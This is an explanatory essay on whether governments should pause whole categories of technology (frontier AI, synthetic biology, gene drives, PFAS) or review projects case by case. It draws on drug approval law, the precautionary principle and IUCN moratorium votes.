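# Pausing a whole category of AI development or reviewing it case by case, and whether a pause can wait for a completed risk assessment

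## Pausing a whole category and reviewing one case at a time

A moratorium on a technology is a temporary halt to every activity in a stated category, such as editing genes that children will inherit or building AI systems above a certain size. Supporters usually want it to last until somebody has assessed the risks and oversight is in place. Opponents tend to reply that the category is too broad to assess as a whole, and that regulators should review each project separately. This dispute is older in biotechnology than in AI, and it continues there. In 2025, members of a global conservation union voted down a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species (IUCN, 2025).

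The question is whether a government may halt all work of one kind, including harmless projects, until someone has assessed the risks, or must judge each project and stop only the ones that fail. People on both sides use "ban", "pause" and "review" loosely, so these terms need defining first.

### Pause, ban, review and permit

A category-level pause, or moratorium, stops every project in the category regardless of its merits, even an unusually safe one. The pause is temporary because it has a lifting condition, something that must be true, done or decided before work resumes or the rules relax. A permanent ban has no lifting condition and ends only if the people who made it repeal it. In a report on AI, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) likewise distinguishes campaigners who want a technology banned outright from those who want its deployment to stop for a time, so that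 people can debate its effects on society and find out whether safeguards would work.

The words "moratorium" and "ban" are unreliable guides to how much a measure prohibits. In a 2019 text that UNAM Global reprinted, a group of scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. They wanted a fixed period with no clinical use, not a permanent ban. Beyond that, each nation would voluntarily commit to approving no use unless certain conditions held. Their "moratorium" therefore covered both a blanket halt and something much closer to a licensing rule. *An anatomy of digital technology bans* similarly notes that measures called technology bans rarely amount to complete prohibitions.

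Case-by-case review means judging each product, experiment or AI model separately and allowing or refusing it on its own evidence. This definition leaves open the important question of what an applicant may do while the review is running. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) places the possibilities on a spectrum from exemption, where nobody needs a permit, to prohibition, where nobody can get one, with permits in between. It defines a permit as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit.

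Permits can be general or specific. For a general permit, the agency studies a class of activity once, in advance, and then lets everyone who fits the class go ahead unless it withdraws the approval ("permitted until prohibited", in Biber and Ruhl's phrase). For a specific permit, the applicant submits detailed information about one project, the agency examines it and negotiates terms, and the activity stays off limits until the agency agrees ("prohibited until permitted"). With a general permit, the agency usually has to make findings about the whole class at the start, including whether it is likely to cause significant harm, but has very little to do afterwards. With specific permits, it can start with almost no findings, but it then needs a large staff and a procedure for every application.

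Biber and Ruhl think specific permits are worthwhile when a single project has a large risk or possible benefit that careful permit terms can change. They also note that paperwork and legal fees burden small applicants most, and that firms already holding a permit have an advantage over newcomers. But individual applications, taken together, give the regulator information about the whole field that it could not easily get otherwise.

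Prohibition with permits combines both approaches. It bans the whole category by default and allows individual members once each has passed its own review.

### Drug approval

Medicine is the familiar example of case-by-case review. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from bringing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application for that drug. The applicant must submit full reports of the safety and effectiveness tests, the drug's complete composition, a description of how and where it will be made, any samples the government requests, and the proposed labelling. The Secretary of Health, in practice the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then has 180 days to approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing, unless the two agree to a longer period.

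The bar covers every new drug, and Congress did not require anyone to establish how dangerous new drugs are as a class before it applied. It is never lifted for the whole category, only for one drug at a time. A category-level pause, by contrast, ends for everyone at once and allows no exceptions by application while it lasts.

The statute prohibits selling a drug without permission, but it exempts, on conditions, drugs that qualified experts are only investigating. A sponsor can begin a trial in humans 30 days after submitting its design and the earlier laboratory or animal results, unless the FDA stops it. The FDA can do so at any time, before or during the trial, with a "clinical hold" if it finds an unreasonable risk to the people taking part. If the sponsor asks in writing for the hold to end, the FDA must give a reasoned decision within 30 days.

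Drug review does not have to start from scratch each time. The maker of a generic drug can file a shorter application showing, among other things, that its active ingredient, strength and route of administration are the same as those of the approved drug. The FDA must also withdraw an approval, after notice and a hearing, if later evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, and the Secretary can suspend approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard.

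A single law can also combine these instruments. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until federal rules exist, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

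### Four choices that fix a pause

Anyone drafting a pause has to settle which things it covers, which activity stops, what lifts it, and who decides. Suppose, for example, that companies start selling a "focus headset" that sends a weak electric current through the scalp and supposedly helps students concentrate. Nobody knows how years of daily use would affect teenagers, and some members of parliament want a pause.

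A pause on headsets has to define what counts as a headset. "Any device that passes current through the head" would also cover hospital equipment for treating depression. "Headsets for healthy customers" would exclude that equipment, but makers could avoid the pause by advertising their product as a treatment. A threshold of, say, one milliamp is easy to check, but a company could still sell a headset that runs at 0.9 milliamps.

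The members also have to choose which activities to pause. They could stop laboratory research, trials with volunteers, manufacture, sale, use in schools, or all of these. If only sale stops, trials can still produce evidence about the headsets. If everything stops, the only new evidence will come from people who bought one before the pause. The 2019 call for a moratorium on genome editing was limited to certain clinical uses. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains that the halt would have covered implanting edited embryos and creating children from edited eggs or sperm, while laboratory research and work on body cells that do not pass to the next generation could continue.

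Pauses also differ in the condition for lifting them. A pause might end after two years, when a panel publishes a study, when a study finds that harm stays under a stated level, or when a licensing office opens. A pause that lasts until a panel publishes a study would end even if the findings were alarming, while one that requires a finding of low harm might never end.

Somebody has to judge whether the condition holds. This could be the health minister, an independent panel, parliament or conceivably the manufacturers. The drafters should also settle whether the pause lapses or continues if that person or body does nothing, because a minister who would rather not decide will end up with that default.

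The finished rule might read: no company may sell a headset stronger than one milliamp to anyone under 18 until the medicines agency has published a study of two years' use and parliament has voted to end the pause. Changing any of the four parts would make it a different proposal, so two members who both say they favour "a pause on headsets" may agree on very little.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

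Proposals to pause something until its risks are known depend on what "risk" means, and specialists use the word more narrowly than most people do. A hazard is a source of potential harm, and exposure is contact with it. The National Academies' *Definitions of Selected Terms* gives roughly these meanings for harmful substances. Risk requires both hazard and exposure. SETAC, a society of environmental toxicologists and chemists, gives the example of a chemical that causes fish to have fewer young. Laboratory tests of its toxicity show how much of it causes that effect, and exposure is the amount in the water where the fish live. Both measurements are needed to estimate the risk, which is the probable drop in the number of young. A very toxic chemical in a sealed drum poses little risk to fish. With the headset, the hazard is what current can do to a developing brain, and exposure depends on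 how many teenagers wear one, how strong the current is and how many hours they wear it.

A risk assessment is a structured estimate of what harm could occur, how likely it is and how severe it would be. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *About Risk Assessment*, assessors usually set the purpose and scope first, then gather measurements of the hazard and estimate how often and how heavily people or wildlife will be exposed to it. They combine this with what they know about the hazard's effects, then describe the risk and how reliable their estimate is.

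Risk assessors usually lack some of the information they need, so they fill the gaps with judgment, and every estimate carries some uncertainty. When data are missing, they generally err on the side of protection. For instance, if they don't know how much more sensitive children are than adults, they may divide the safe adult dose by ten. The officials who receive the result can send it back and ask for more data, so an assessment often goes through several rounds. Anyone who sets a condition such as "until the risk assessment is complete" therefore needs to specify which round counts.

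### Burden of proof and precaution

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the headset studies come back mixed. With the same data, the headsets stay off the market if the makers carry the burden and stay on sale if the agency does.

Drug law places the burden of proof differently at different stages. To sell a drug, a company must show that it is safe, and the FDA must refuse approval if the tests "do not show" safety, even if they don't show danger. To stop a trial on safety grounds, the FDA must itself find that the risk to participants is unreasonable. To withdraw approval on safety grounds, the FDA must present new evidence, but that evidence need only show that the drug's safety is no longer established.

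The precautionary principle is the view that a serious threat can justify protective action before anyone has fully established cause and effect. It has weak and strong forms, and much of the disagreement about it arises because some people attack one form while others defend the other. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Strobeyko quotes in *Application of Precautionary Principle to Synthetic Biology Research*. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle does not specify which measure to choose, so a warning label might satisfy it as well as a halt.

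In the strong form, the mere possibility of harm is enough to block an activity. Strobeyko's example is a demand from campaigners that regulators treat synthetic microbes as "dangerous until proven harmless". Drug approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't require proof that a drug is harmless, a standard few drugs would meet. A company has to show that its drug is safe under the conditions on the label, and the FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks.

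Christopher Wareham and Cecilia Nardini, whose work Strobeyko reviews, propose a sliding scale in which the greater the potential harm, the stronger the evidence of safety an activity needs before it may go ahead. The European Commission says precautionary measures should be proportionate, consistent and non-discriminatory, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to review as new data come in. The measures should also make it possible to assign the burden of proof, meaning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

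The standard criticism of the precautionary principle, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that it takes into account the harm an activity might do but not the good. Wareham and Nardini describe a related "precautionary paradox". If the slightest chance of catastrophe is enough to stop a project, and stopping the project could itself lead to harm, the principle seems to forbid both courses. Per Sandin and colleagues argue that the principle is no vaguer than other decision rules, and suggest a minimum probability below which it would not apply. Wareham and Nardini reply that often nobody can tell whether a project falls above that minimum. They propose that public deliberation set the minimum and experts estimate the probability. Where experts have no basis for an estimate, Wareham and Nardini would put the chance of harm at 50 percent, which would suspend the project, though that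 figure is a convention for handling ignorance and contains no information about the project.

### Models, training, deployment and the frontier

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A language model uses these numbers to calculate a likely next piece of text from the text it is given. By repeating this, it can write a letter or a working program. People normally use a larger system that combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters, or tools that let the model search the web.

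Training is the process that sets the model's numbers. In the basic version, a computer shows the model a piece of text with the continuation hidden, compares the model's prediction with the actual continuation, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages use other signals, such as people's ratings of answers or automatic checks of whether code runs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and lawmakers often use it as a stand-in for how capable the model will be. Developers cannot easily tell what a model can do from its numbers, so they find out largely by testing it during and after training.

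Deployment means putting a trained model to use. A company may offer it through an app, sell access to other firms, or publish the weights so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Many companies also use a new model in-house before releasing it to customers, and definitions differ on whether this counts as deployment. A pause on deployment would let developers keep building and testing models, somewhat as the drug statute allows trials, while a pause on training would prevent new models from being created.

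"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from translation to programming, so a program that only plays chess is not frontier AI, however well it plays. Because the term is relative, an unchanged model can stop being frontier AI when a competitor releases something better.

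## The dispute over synthetic biology, 2004 to 2025

For two decades, campaigners, ethicists and conservationists have argued over whether to halt all releases of engineered organisms or judge each one separately. In 2004 they were arguing about genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which are plants, animals or microbes with genes altered in a laboratory. By 2010 they were arguing about synthetic biology, a more ambitious kind of genetic engineering in which researchers build or redesign organisms using simplified, standardised stretches of genetic code. Much of the early work used microbes, for example to make fuel.

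The main forum was the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, public agencies, campaign groups, zoos and Indigenous peoples' organisations. Members vote on motions at a congress that normally meets every four years. A motion that passes becomes IUCN policy but has no legal force in any country.

### The 2004 moratorium

In November 2004, at a congress in Bangkok, IUCN members called for a moratorium on further releases of GMOs into the environment. IUCN's *A moratorium on the further release of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)* (2004) would stop releases until GMOs "can be demonstrated to be safe for biodiversity, and for human and animal health", with safety shown "beyond reasonable doubt".

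That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, applied here to the absence of harm. The members did not say which tests would count or who would judge the results. They also left it unclear whether a single crop could go ahead once someone had shown it was safe, or had to wait until someone had shown that all GMOs were safe.

The sponsors' first draft was milder. It appears in *The full spec on World Conservation Union's call for a GM moratorium* (2004), published by GMWatch, a campaign group critical of genetic engineering. The sponsors wrote that possible harms needed weighing against benefits for the world's food supply, and asked IUCN's Council for guidance on "sustainable GMOs". Members dropped both passages. They added a request that the director general compile a report within a year on how GMOs spread and affect biodiversity and human health, but they did not make the end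 of the moratorium depend on it. A companion resolution, IUCN's *Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs) and biodiversity* (2004), called for longer-term work on the risks, "within reasonable resources".

IUCN counts the votes of governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) separately. According to the IUCN notice that GMWatch reproduced, governments cast 84 votes for the moratorium and 48 against, with 12 abstentions. NGOs cast 219 votes for and 22 against, with 59 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, about 64 percent of government votes and 91 percent of NGO votes were in favour.

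Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden said they could not support the resolution. Sweden's environment ministry said it shared much of the sentiment, but that Swedish regulation was strict and assessed environmental effects case by case. The Seychelles ministry objected that nobody was likely to establish the safety of GMOs soon, and that useful applications, especially in medicine, would go unused in the meantime. Seychelles had also joined the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safe handling and trade of modified organisms, and the ministry thought a moratorium contradicted it. The two ministries had made most of the arguments that opponents of a pause would use in 2012 and 2025.

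### "Prudent vigilance"

In May 2010 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had made a bacterium's entire genome from chemicals and that it worked inside a living cell. President Barack Obama asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to review the field, and it published its report, *New Directions*, that December.

The commissioners did not think anyone had created life, because the scientists had put their genome, a variant of one from an existing species, into a cell that was already alive. The commissioners judged that synthetic biology so far had limited capabilities and posed limited risks, and they saw no reason at that time for a moratorium or additional federal regulation.

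The commissioners recommended "prudent vigilance". They said somebody should assess a project's likely benefits and its safety and security risks, both before it starts and afterwards, and the government should be able to limit a technology's use when necessary. They also wanted a reasonable risk assessment before any release of a synthetic organism into the field. This precondition applies to each release separately, so a laboratory working on something else would not have to wait for it.

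They paired this with a principle of "regulatory parsimony": no more oversight than justice, fairness, security and safety require. They argued that precise limits are a poor fit for emerging technologies, which are still taking shape, and that too much restriction could prevent researchers from developing safeguards. The safeguards argument is a serious objection to a halt on research. It has less force against a halt on release alone, which would let laboratories work on safeguards but not test them in the field.

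Prudent vigilance also depends on someone carrying out the oversight. The commissioners had asked the government to take the first steps on several recommendations within 18 months. In March 2012, Zielinska reported in *A Call to Ban Synthetic Biology* that many of the commission's 18 recommendations remained unfinished, though some were due that year.

### The 2012 Principles

Three campaigning organisations, Friends of the Earth, the International Center for Technology Assessment and the ETC Group, complained that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle. In March 2012 they published their own proposal, "Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology", with the support of more than 100 organisations (Zielinska gives the total as 111).

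They called for a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms, cells and genomes. Research could continue. As Slobodian, Winter and colleagues, in *Governance of synthetic biology and biodiversity conservation*, and the ethicist Gregory Kaebnick report the text, the conditions for ending the moratorium included these:

- Governments had carried out assessments, with the full participation of the public.
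- Governments had also developed international oversight mechanisms.
- Somebody had "fully considered" alternatives to the uses of synthetic biology.

The signatories also wanted oversight designed specifically for synthetic biology, to take account of what they called the "unique characteristics" of synthetic organisms.

As written, the 2012 moratorium looks easier to end than the 2004 one. Its conditions are mostly tasks for governments, whereas the 2004 moratorium could end only if the evidence showed that GMOs were safe.

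The signatories also tried to answer a common complaint about precaution, that nobody can prove a technology harmless, so testing would never end. They took their wording of the precautionary principle from the earlier Wingspread Statement. Kaebnick reads this wording as dividing the burden of proof. Opponents of a project must first identify a threat and describe roughly how the harm would happen, and only then must the developers show that the threat is no obstacle.

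### Kaebnick's reply

Kaebnick led research on synthetic biology at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, which published his reply, *Carefully Precautionary about Synthetic Biology?*, within weeks. He mainly criticized the condition about alternatives. The signatories had not said which alternatives governments must consider first, or what considering them "fully" would involve. Kaebnick found it hard to imagine how anyone could satisfy such a standard, so he concluded that the effect was "a call for prohibition rather than a call for precaution".

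Kaebnick's objection to the condition on alternatives is a good one. If a company wants to sell fuel made by engineered microbes, the alternatives might include fuel from crops, electric cars or less driving, and a critic could always name another. If a moratorium ends only when every condition is met, one impossible condition makes it permanent. But the objection doesn't apply to the other conditions. People can check whether a government has published an assessment or set up an oversight body, even if they argue about its quality. The signatories could also have fixed the weak condition by naming the alternatives and setting a date. So Kaebnick showed that this moratorium was badly drafted, not that any moratorium on synthetic biology must become a ban.

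His other argument concerned the category itself. Organisms do not share any special physical characteristics just because somebody has modified their genes, he wrote, so there are no "unique characteristics" for a special set of rules to address. A yeast that dies outside its steel tank and a bacterium that somebody designed to live in the human gut are both products of synthetic biology, but they could do very different kinds of harm. Kaebnick wanted regulators to look at the traits of particular organisms and at the plausible threats that come with those traits. He thought adjustments to the existing procedures of the US environmental, drug and agriculture agencies might be enough, and he called it false that the field had so far had little oversight. (Whether anyone can assess a broad category in advance is a general question with a literature of its own.)

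Kaebnick also thought the moratorium was too narrow in covering release and commerce but not pure research. Researchers had recently made a variant of H5N1 bird flu that could pass easily between people and would probably kill a very large share of those it infected. He wasn't sure they had used synthetic biology, but somebody could have. He suspected that the signatories had concentrated on commerce because they disliked corporations, and that some of them thought synthetic organisms were wrong in themselves. He found that last question interesting, but thought they should have argued it openly.

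Kaebnick did concede, however, that the demand for more caution was "a useful corrective", because participants in the debate had largely rejected the precautionary principle. He thought the commission had leaned heavily towards promoting the science, and that "prudent vigilance" sounded substantial but would not really slow anything down. He found the Wingspread formula arguably clearer, but still too vague to satisfy developers who wanted to know exactly what they had to prove. He also agreed with the ecologist Allison Snow, who had testified to the commission, that some kinds of work were good candidates for at least a temporary ban. One was the deliberate release of synthetic microbes, such as gut bacteria altered to turn plant fibre into raw material for fuel.

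That last concession was an exception to case-by-case review, since a temporary bar on "deliberate release of synthetic microbes" would stop the harmless microbes along with the dangerous ones. Kaebnick could accept a pause on a small category whose members shared a plausible way of causing harm, but he objected to a category defined by laboratory technique.

### Gene drives and the Convention on Biological Diversity

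Gene drives, the next technology to divide the two sides, could cause harm in a much clearer way. Normally, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an even chance of passing to any one of its young. An engineered gene drive raises the altered copy's chance, in some designs almost to 100 percent. The altered gene can then spread through a wild population from a small number of released animals, even if it makes its carriers less fertile. Researchers hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria and against invasive species. The same mechanism could make a mistake very hard to reverse, since animals would carry the altered gene beyond the places where it was released.

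In November 2018 governments adopted a decision on gene drives, Decision 14/19, under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties that the United States has not joined. They had urged precaution on synthetic biology in general in an earlier decision. As Slobodian and colleagues summarise it, the governments now called on countries to take a precautionary approach to engineered gene drives and, before introducing one into the environment, to obtain the free, prior and informed consent, or the "approval and involvement", of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The text also calls for a case-by-case risk assessment and measures to manage the risks before a country considers any such introduction, including experimental ones.

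The call for precaution covers gene drives as a class, but the preconditions apply to each release. An island community can consent only to releases on or near its own island, and a risk assessment of one modified mosquito does not establish that the next one is safe. The decision therefore allows a first release before anyone has established that gene drives in general are safe, whereas a moratorium on the 2004 model would have required that to be established first.

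It resembles a prohibition with permits, but a loose one that leaves a government considerable room to go ahead quickly. The parties did not create an international office to issue permits, so each government judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. They also required consent only "as appropriate" and in accordance with national circumstances and legislation.

### Two motions in Abu Dhabi

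IUCN members returned to the subject in October 2025, at a congress in Abu Dhabi, and this time both positions were on the ballot.

IUCN's Council proposed Motion 087, a policy on synthetic biology in relation to nature conservation that the previous congress had ordered. According to IUCN (2025), the German environment ministry and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for the work, and the organisers decided not to ask companies or campaign groups for money. An assembly with representatives of 15 member organisations took a training course, deliberated for a week and produced 80 recommendations. A working group then wrote the policy, which received more than 800 comments over two rounds of review.

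The policy is a framework for deciding case by case how, when and under what conditions people might use synthetic biology. It covers uses in conservation, as well as uses in industry, farming or medicine that might affect nature. It includes the principle of free, prior and informed consent. IUCN (2025) warned against reading the policy as support for or opposition to synthetic biology.

Members who wanted a pause proposed Motion 133. The draft that went to the full assembly, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), would have asked members not to consider releasing genetically modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread in natural ecosystems, including gene-drive organisms and modified communities of microbes. The request also covered the release of loose or encapsulated genetic material that switches genes off in the environment.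 The draft would have allowed contained research and work on vaccines, except for the release of vaccines that spread on their own between wild animals.

This category was far smaller than the one in 2004, and its drafters had moved partway towards Kaebnick's position. They still started from genetic modification, but then picked out the organisms that could multiply and travel, an ability obviously connected to harm.

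Under the draft, the pause would have lasted until an IUCN congress "formally votes to decide otherwise". IUCN's commission on environmental law would also have assessed the legal, ethical and conceptual questions and reported to the Council, but neither its report nor any particular scientific finding would have ended the pause. Since the congress normally meets every four years, members could hardly have lifted the pause before 2029. Everyone can recognise a vote, whereas people could disagree about whether a standard such as "beyond reasonable doubt" or "fully considered" had been met. But the draft gave developers no indication of what evidence would persuade the voters.

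The draft contained rival wordings in brackets, which show how far apart the negotiators were. One proposed title replaced "moratorium" with "precautionary deferment". The original text declared the genetic engineering of wild species incompatible with the values of conservation, while an alternative said only that people disagreed about this. In one passage the drafters noted that existing treaties and guidance already gave regulators a framework for assessing the risks, but a bracketed phrase in the next would have barred releases until "robust risk assessment frameworks" had been developed. The assembly changed the title and several paragraphs of the draft before members voted on it.

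### The votes

The negotiators had discussed merging the two motions but decided to keep them separate. On 14 October Germany asked the assembly to hold back Motion 087 until members had the text of Motion 133. Nyingi, Bertram and colleagues (2025) report in *IUCN World Conservation Congress Highlights* that the session chair ruled against the request and that members upheld his ruling after a challenge. Members then amended Motion 087 once and adopted it. Supporters put the majority at 88 percent in Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025).

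Motion 133 came up the next day. *Summary of the 2025 IUCN World Conservation Congress* (Nyingi, Bertram and colleagues, 2025) describes a long opening argument over procedure. Minderoo, an Australian organisation, argued that the motion broke IUCN's statutes because it contradicted Decision 14/19 on gene drives. Members from Germany, Benin, Canada and Switzerland disagreed. The president suggested asking the resolutions committee, but members narrowly voted to end the debate, so nobody ruled on the objection. The objection does not look strong, because Decision 14/19 sets conditions for countries that are considering a release but does not oblige any country to make one, so a member could refrain from all releases without contradicting it.

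The assembly approved five amendments to Motion 133 and then rejected the motion. GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), which carries an article by the campaign group Beyond GM, and Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* both give the margin as one vote. Truthdig places this vote before the one on Motion 087, but the assembly's daily records show the opposite order, so members already had a case-by-case policy when they rejected the pause proposed in Motion 133.

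Neither account gives the result by chamber. As in 2004, IUCN counted two chambers separately, and a motion has to win in both. IUCN's *6th Sitting vote results* (2025) distinguish Category A, which is governments and their agencies, from Categories B and C together, which are NGOs and Indigenous peoples' organisations. A motion could lose by one vote in one chamber and win comfortably in the other, so "one vote" need not mean that the membership as a whole was evenly split. IUCN's *Vote results* (2025) indicate that only IUCN members can see individual voting records, so outsiders cannot tell who voted which way.

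If 88 percent of votes went to Motion 087 and Motion 133 lost by one, many members probably voted for both, though abstentions and attendance could account for some of the overlap. Voting for both was consistent, since a member could want case-by-case review for most of synthetic biology and a pause for wild organisms that spread by themselves. No single motion before the assembly offered this combination.

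### Reasons for and against the pause

Supporters of the pause argued mainly that releases would be irreversible and that too little was known about them. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth told Grist that the science was new, that no data showed such releases could be safe, and that nobody could undo them. She wanted precautionary regulations, robust risk assessments and the consent of affected communities to come first. Franziska Achterberg of Save Our Seeds, quoted in GMWatch's *No undo button for nature*, said there was no evidence that the technologies would help nature at all. More than 100 scientists and other experts signed an open letter supporting the moratorium. According to Truthdig, they argued that no robust framework existed to "guarantee" that releases would not cause ecological harm. A guarantee is at least as strict a standard as proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the objection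 the Seychelles ministry raised in 2004 would also apply to it.

Some supporters distrusted case-by-case review itself. In its article for GMWatch, Beyond GM predicted that case-by-case assessment would turn into "carte blanche", and said that merely adopting such a policy gave developers the legitimacy they wanted. It cited the history of agricultural biotechnology in general terms but did not show how many applications regulators had refused or restricted, the evidence needed to test the claim.

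Opponents of the pause argued that conservation is already losing and should not give up tools. The Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS, 2025) pointed to accelerating species loss, climate change and health crises, and welcomed Motion 087 as a way to use the technology responsibly. Another open letter, also backed by more than 100 scientists, urged IUCN to keep gene editing available because it might restore genetic diversity to endangered species. Revive & Restore called Motion 133 the work of a small group of activists opposed to GMOs, which is hard to reconcile with the motion losing by only one vote. Revive & Restore also had a direct interest in the outcome because it funds biotechnology projects for conservation, and in *Innovation Wins* it described the defeat of Motion 133 as "mission critical".

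Before the vote, WCS had described Motion 133 as a blanket moratorium on all uses of synthetic biology in nature. It said the motion might block substitutes for the horseshoe crab blood that laboratories use in medical testing, gene-edited crops that help farmers recover from plant diseases, and research to reduce malaria. Only the malaria example clearly fits the draft that reached the assembly. A crab-blood substitute does not require anyone to release a wild organism, and crops are not wild species, but the draft's pause did cover modified mosquitoes that could breed and spread. WCS said the malaria research could save hundreds of thousands of lives. Blocking it was the most serious harm anyone attributed to the motion, and the objection that supporters of the pause most needed to answer.

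Supporters of a pause also made an argument that safety data and lives saved could not fully answer. Joann Sy, a scientific adviser to the French pollinator charity POLLINIS, questioned whether engineering wild species fits IUCN's mission at all. She told Truthdig that accepting it as a normal part of managing ecosystems would change the ethos of conservation. That objection would stand even if a laboratory showed that a modified frog was harmless. For members who shared it, a pause that ended by vote made more sense than one that ended with a risk assessment, because they were asking the membership to decide what conservation is for.

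## Whether a broad category can be assessed in advance

Several of the arguments against a pause on synthetic biology rest on the general objection that nobody could ever finish the assessment needed to end the pause. This objection has four steps.

1. A risk assessment needs a specified thing, in a specified setting, and a specified harm.
2. The members of a broad category differ too much for one estimate to cover them.
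3. So nobody can ever complete an assessment of the category.
4. A pause that lasts until somebody completes one is therefore a ban under another name.

German industry made a legal version of this argument about PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a group of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals that make jackets waterproof and pans non-stick, and that barely break down in the environment. In 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed banning nearly all of them together. *On the UPFAS-Restriction Proposal* (2026), written by lawyers for the Federation of German Industries (BDI), argues that the EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires regulators to show a risk for each substance separately. It adds that no hazard data exist for the vast majority of PFAS, and that the five governments extrapolated from a few well-known ones to thousands of others.

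The lawyers were working for industry, but the gap in the data is real. The European Court of Auditors complained in November 2026 that companies had not registered most PFAS, which left the EU with little information about their hazards, according to onvista's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026). But the auditors mainly criticized the EU for regulating PFAS too slowly, so both sides can cite the missing data.

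### What an assessor of one organism measures

The first premise is close to how specialists describe their work. SYNENERGENE's *Adaptive Biosafety Assessment as a Learning Process* (2017) draws on a small expert workshop and later interviews with eight experts and stakeholders, all part of a European project on the governance of synthetic biology. Campaign groups missed the workshop because the ETC Group had arranged its own for the same day. The participants thought existing GMO rules could handle most current applications, and that assessors still had to work case by case. One interviewee said the definition of synthetic biology mattered less than the question "What is different about the application?"

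Suppose a company wants to release a bacterium engineered to digest spilled oil. The assessor first has to decide what needs protecting, perhaps the shellfish in one bay, and take baseline measurements there before the release. The assessor then compares the new strain with a "comparator", here the unmodified strain, whose behaviour biologists already know. The assessor checks whether the new strain reproduces faster or spreads further, and whether it can cause disease or pass its altered genes to other microbes. If the designers have added a kill switch, a genetic circuit that should destroy the cell outside its intended conditions, the assessor also has to follow the bacteria over many generations, because a single mutation can make the switch less effective.

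The assessor's questions depend on how the bacterium is used. If the same bacterium stays in a steel tank, the assessor mostly needs to know how likely it is to escape and what would happen if it did. If the company sells only a purified enzyme with no living cells in it, most of these questions no longer apply.

None of these measurements would reveal anything about a modified mosquito. The first premise, that nobody can measure "the risk of synthetic biology", is therefore true. But assessors can measure the risk of a group as well as of a single organism, provided that the group's members share whatever property causes the harm.

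An assessor can also specify the harm without specifying the organism. *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks* (Oye, 2012) separates three security risks of synthetic biology. People could order DNA by mail and so get around the physical controls on dangerous microbes, more people could acquire the necessary skills, and published research could help an attacker. Part of the evidence on mail-order DNA came from Guardian reporters, who in 2006 ordered fragments of the smallpox sequence from several commercial suppliers. None of the suppliers flagged the orders as suspicious. This weakness in how suppliers screened their customers mattered for any dangerous sequence, not only smallpox.

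Single organisms can be nearly as hard to assess as categories. Some partly synthetic organisms may differ so much from natural ones that no comparator exists, and the combined effect of many genetic changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Gene drives are hard to assess for another reason: assessors normally loosen containment one step at a time, collecting data at each step, but a gene drive has to spread to be useful. Several people SYNENERGENE consulted wondered how anyone could collect the data safely, though the project also recorded the opposing view that contained fitness tests and a controlled, stepwise introduction would be enough.

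### Labels and mechanisms

The truth of the second premise depends on whether the members of a category share a mechanism of harm or only a label, such as a purpose or a laboratory technique.

American regulators faced this problem with flame retardants. In 2015 a coalition petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban certain products, including mattresses and children's products, that contained organohalogen flame retardants. These chemicals slow the spread of fire and contain a halogen, such as bromine or chlorine. The commission's staff advised it to refuse because, apart from the halogen, the chemicals mainly shared a use and not a specific kind of toxicity. The commissioners granted the petition anyway and asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to plan a hazard assessment of the whole class.

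In the National Academies' *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants* (2019), a committee listed 161 of these chemicals and compared their structures and predicted biological effects with those of related substances. It concluded that the chemicals could not be assessed as a single class but could be sorted into 14 subclasses whose members were similar enough to assess together. The committee advised making subclasses as broad as the analysis allowed, since very narrow ones would defeat the purpose of assessing chemicals by class.

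The staff were right that "flame retardant" was a poor category for an assessment, but wrong if they thought the only alternative was to assess the chemicals one by one. The second premise is true of the 161 chemicals together but much weaker for each of the 14 subclasses.

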